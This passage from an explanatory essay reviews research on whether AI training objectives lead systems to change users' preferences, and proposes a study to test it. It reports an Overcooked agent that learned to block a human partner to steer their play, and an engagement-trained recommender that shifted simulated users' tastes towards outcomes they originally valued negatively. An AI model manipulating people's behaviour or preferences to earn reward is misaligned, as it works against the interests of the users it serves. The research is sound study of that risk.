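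Simulated users also differ from Derek in that researchers often try to stop them from changing. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) gives each simulated user a goal at the start and rewards it for keeping to that goal and sounding natural. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a language model to judge how well a simulated person stays in character, and rewards consistency with a score between 0 and 1. Both aims are sensible, since a simulated customer is less useful if it forgets its goal.

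But suppose a designer trained Derek's assistant with a simulated Derek whose preferences never changed. He would ask to be a poet, become one and go on rating the life at +10. Nine years of encouragement would total 90 under both the initial and real-time objectives, so training would not reveal that the real Derek's real-time total would be −90.

Training with a simulated Charlie whose target never changed would work much like Farquhar and colleagues' method for removing incentives. The assistant would have no reason to learn to frighten him, but changes like Derek's, which are side effects, would still happen.

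*TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trains a simulated user on real dialogues to model how a user's intentions develop over a conversation. The paper uses this simulated user in a marketing benchmark that measures both persuasion and the quality of replies, and finds that better replies don't necessarily lead to higher conversion rates. A system trained to raise conversion could earn reward by changing what the simulated customers intend to do. However, that would be evidence about maximising a seller's objective, not the customer's own initial reward.

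### Training that changes people

An early experiment with real people used Overcooked, the cooking game from the earlier thought experiment. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) wanted a system that could lead a human partner to play better. They trained it on recordings of pairs of people playing together, without letting it practise on anyone. The first part of the experiment used 25 recordings, each 1,200 steps long. The training algorithm could combine pieces of different games, so the system could learn a tactic that nobody in the recordings had used.

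In one task, a soup was worth double if the system's human partner delivered it. The system learned to put a plate on the counter near its partner and then go to fetch ingredients. In one game, the partner dropped the onion they were carrying and plated the soup. Hong and colleagues found no example of this tactic in the recordings, although people had sometimes put plates down or picked up nearby plates.

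The researchers then tried to change how partners played for the rest of the game. Soups made only of tomatoes were now worth double. The system also learned to estimate its partner's current strategy. It blocked the way to the onions while the partner seemed to be heading for them, and returned to its own work once the partner turned to the tomatoes.

Ten people played with the trained systems, and the researchers recorded 30 games of 400 steps for each method and kitchen layout. Scores were much higher in the last 100 steps than in the first 100. To check whether the human's behaviour mattered, the researchers paired the systems with a scripted partner that always chose onions. The new method's advantage disappeared, which suggests that it had come from influencing people, not from better cooking.

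The reward in this experiment was the game's score, which the researchers set and which changes in the partner's views could not alter. The system learned to change a person's behaviour because doing so earned more of this fixed reward, much as Charlie's assistant changes his target. But the partners never chose the reward, and Hong and colleagues measured the partners' behaviour rather than their preferences. Someone who gives up on the onions because a robot is standing in the way may like onions as much as before.

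*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) measured preferences, but in simulated users. It represented each user's taste as a direction on a circle, with most users starting near 130 degrees. At each of ten steps, the user chose from a selection of items shown by the recommender, and the user's taste could move. Users tended to move towards tastes that they expected the recommender to satisfy. Users whose tastes were near 80 or 270 degrees also chose less randomly, which made it easier to keep them engaged.

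The researchers trained the recommender on the real-time objective, which rewards engagement as measured by the user's taste at the time. They trained one version to look a single step ahead and another to maximise total reward. Because they knew the simulated users' tastes exactly, they could also score the same choices by the users' initial tastes and by the tastes the users would have developed from random recommendations.

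| Recommender | Total by the user's taste at the time | Total by the user's initial taste | Total by the taste developed under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Whole horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Whole horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Planning over the whole horizon raised engagement by 31% and moved most users to one region of the circle. Judged by their original taste, what they chose there had slightly negative value. This matches what the theory predicts for real-time reward. The researchers acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that a system trained this way would act on its incentive to shift preferences. The result therefore shows that a system can learn to exploit such an incentive, but it doesn't show how often real platforms provide one.

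The penalised version is more relevant to Derek because its objective gave equal weight to the three scores in the table, one of which was initial reward. With this objective, users stayed closer to their original tastes, and engagement fell to slightly below that of the version that looked one step ahead. In this setting, including initial reward seems to have limited the system's influence on users.

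That is what one would expect if users whose tastes don't change choose more of what they originally liked. Nothing here is equivalent to poetry, a favourite option that makes people stop liking it. Maximising initial reward alone would probably have produced lock-in instead, and Carroll and colleagues warned in the 2022 paper that it would lead a system to try to keep preferences static. But they did not train a recommender on initial reward alone, so its effect is mixed with that of the comparison with random recommendations.

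### What chatbots do to real preferences

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments in which participants recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI system or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation. The analysis included 944 participants. Among those who talked to the AI system, 70.1% said they would choose AI for a future emotional experience, compared with 45.5% of those who talked to a person.

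The difference is large, but talking to a stranger seems to have changed overall preferences more than talking to a chatbot did. The participant counts in the paper imply that about 68% of the AI group preferred AI before the conversation, so that share rose by only two or three percentage points. In the group that talked to a stranger, it fell from about 62% to 45.5%. However, the questions before and after were not identical, and people who changed their preferences in opposite directions could cancel out in these totals.

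A longer study by Shi and colleagues, with OpenAI, gives better evidence that AI conversations themselves matter. Participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. Before and after, they asked participants whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI and, separately, with a human.

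| Conversation topics | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The study had no group without AI, so it can't show how these preferences would have developed if people had not used it. But random assignment makes it likely that the content of the conversations caused the difference between the groups, and the analysis adjusts for their different starting points. The final analysis covers 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, and those who stayed may have differed from those who left. The answers were also self-reported, and Shi and colleagues did not check whom people actually turned to later.

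Participants in this study used ChatGPT as it was, apart from changes to its voice in some groups. The study did not train a system on any reward, so its results can't show that a training objective caused the shift towards preferring AI. People who received more validation of their feelings were more likely to prefer AI afterwards, even after adjusting for their earlier preferences. If that link is causal, training that encourages validation would also encourage the shift. But people who already felt drawn to the chatbot may have opened up more and so received more validation.

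It is also unclear whether participants came to want something different or learned that chatbots were better listeners than they had expected. In the two shorter experiments, people rated AI's emotional support more highly after trying it. A new desire and a corrected expectation would both count as changes in θ.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to use a companion chatbot or play word games daily, and asked them four weeks after the study ended whether they had continued. Of the 65 people who answered in each group, 14 had continued using the chatbot and 40 had continued playing the games. This measures habit rather than preference, but it counts against the idea that regular contact with a chatbot necessarily makes people want more of it.

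Chatbots can also influence people's goals. In *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026), people who received guidance from a chatbot set more specific goals and made better plans for acting on them than people who used a control chatbot, but they didn't perceive their goals as more difficult. The study compared chatbot designs, not training objectives, and someone can make a goal more specific without wanting anything new. If Derek's assistant had helped him decide to write two poems a week, his ambition would not have changed.

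### How much bears on a fixed initial reward

Whether an AI system changes people's preferences is a separate question from whether its training rewards the change. The 28-day study is fairly good evidence that systems can change preferences, at least about whom to confide in. The simulated recommender shows that training can reward a change in preferences when the reward is real-time engagement. The Overcooked experiment shows that a fixed reward can lead a system to change how real people act.

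None of these experiments isolates the effect of maximising the reward function a person started with. The Overcooked experiment comes closest in its training, but the researchers defined the reward themselves and did not measure preferences. The penalised recommender included initial reward as one of three terms, and its users changed less than those of the unpenalised version. The safeguards in Farquhar and colleagues' simulation also reduced drift.

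The claim about Derek is therefore still based on invented examples, and these experiments do not estimate how large the effect would be in a trained assistant.

### An experiment that would test it

A direct test would need people who, like Derek, want something they might dislike once they have it. Researchers could recruit adults who want to take up a demanding hobby they have never tried, such as daily running or the violin. The hobby should be one that participants could regret for a few months without lasting harm.

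Before assigning participants to groups, the researchers would ask each one to compare possible three-month diaries. Some diaries should include weeks in which the person keeps practising but no longer enjoys it, to identify people who want to keep practising even if they later stop wanting to. The researchers would then fit a reward function to each person's answers and keep it fixed. They should ask the same questions again a week later, before the assistant begins, because people often answer inconsistently and the researchers mustn't mistake this for the assistant's influence.

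The assistant could take the person's frozen reward function as an input, so that one system could serve everyone. Training would maximise the total of that reward over three months of daily sessions. The simulated users would need to be able to lose interest or become more enthusiastic, because otherwise the training could not reproduce the effect under study. In the 2022 recommender experiment, Carroll and colleagues learned a model of changing preferences from records of what users had seen and chosen, then trained recommenders on users simulated with that model. A pilot study of people taking up the hobby could provide similar records.

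Participants would then go at random into one of three groups:

- no assistant;
- the same assistant before the extra training;
- the assistant trained on each person's frozen reward.

The first group shows how people's preferences would have changed anyway. The second is needed because ordinary conversations with a chatbot may also shift preferences, as the 28-day study suggests. If the third group's preferences changed differently from those of both other groups, the extra training would be the likely cause. The researchers should also confirm that the trained assistant earned more initial reward than the untrained one. If it didn't, the training failed, and the result would be little evidence about the effect of the objective.

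At the end, and again a month later, everyone would compare the same diaries as at the start. If more people in the third group than in the first had lost their initial preferences, this would be influence away from θ₀, as in Derek's case. If fewer had, it would suggest reward lock-in. Averaging over everyone could hide both effects, so the researchers should use the reward functions and the pilot to predict in advance who is likely to change in which direction.

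Suppose 30% of people without an assistant would change their ranking in three months, and the researchers wanted an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40% at the usual 5% significance level. They would need about 350 people in each group, or 1,050 in all, roughly as many as Shi and colleagues analysed. They would have to recruit considerably more to allow for dropouts. They would also have to follow up the people who stopped using the assistant, since those who came to dislike the hobby might be the first to stop.

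A fourth group could have an assistant trained on the same reward, but with a strict limit on how far it may shift preferences. The difference in initial reward between the unrestricted assistant and this one would estimate the gap V − V_nat. If the gap were close to zero, designers could protect people from influence with little loss of initial reward.

Derek's case rules out quitting, which no ethics committee would let researchers do with participants. The freedom to quit would probably make the effect smaller, because the assistant loses initial reward when someone comes to hate the violin and gives it up.
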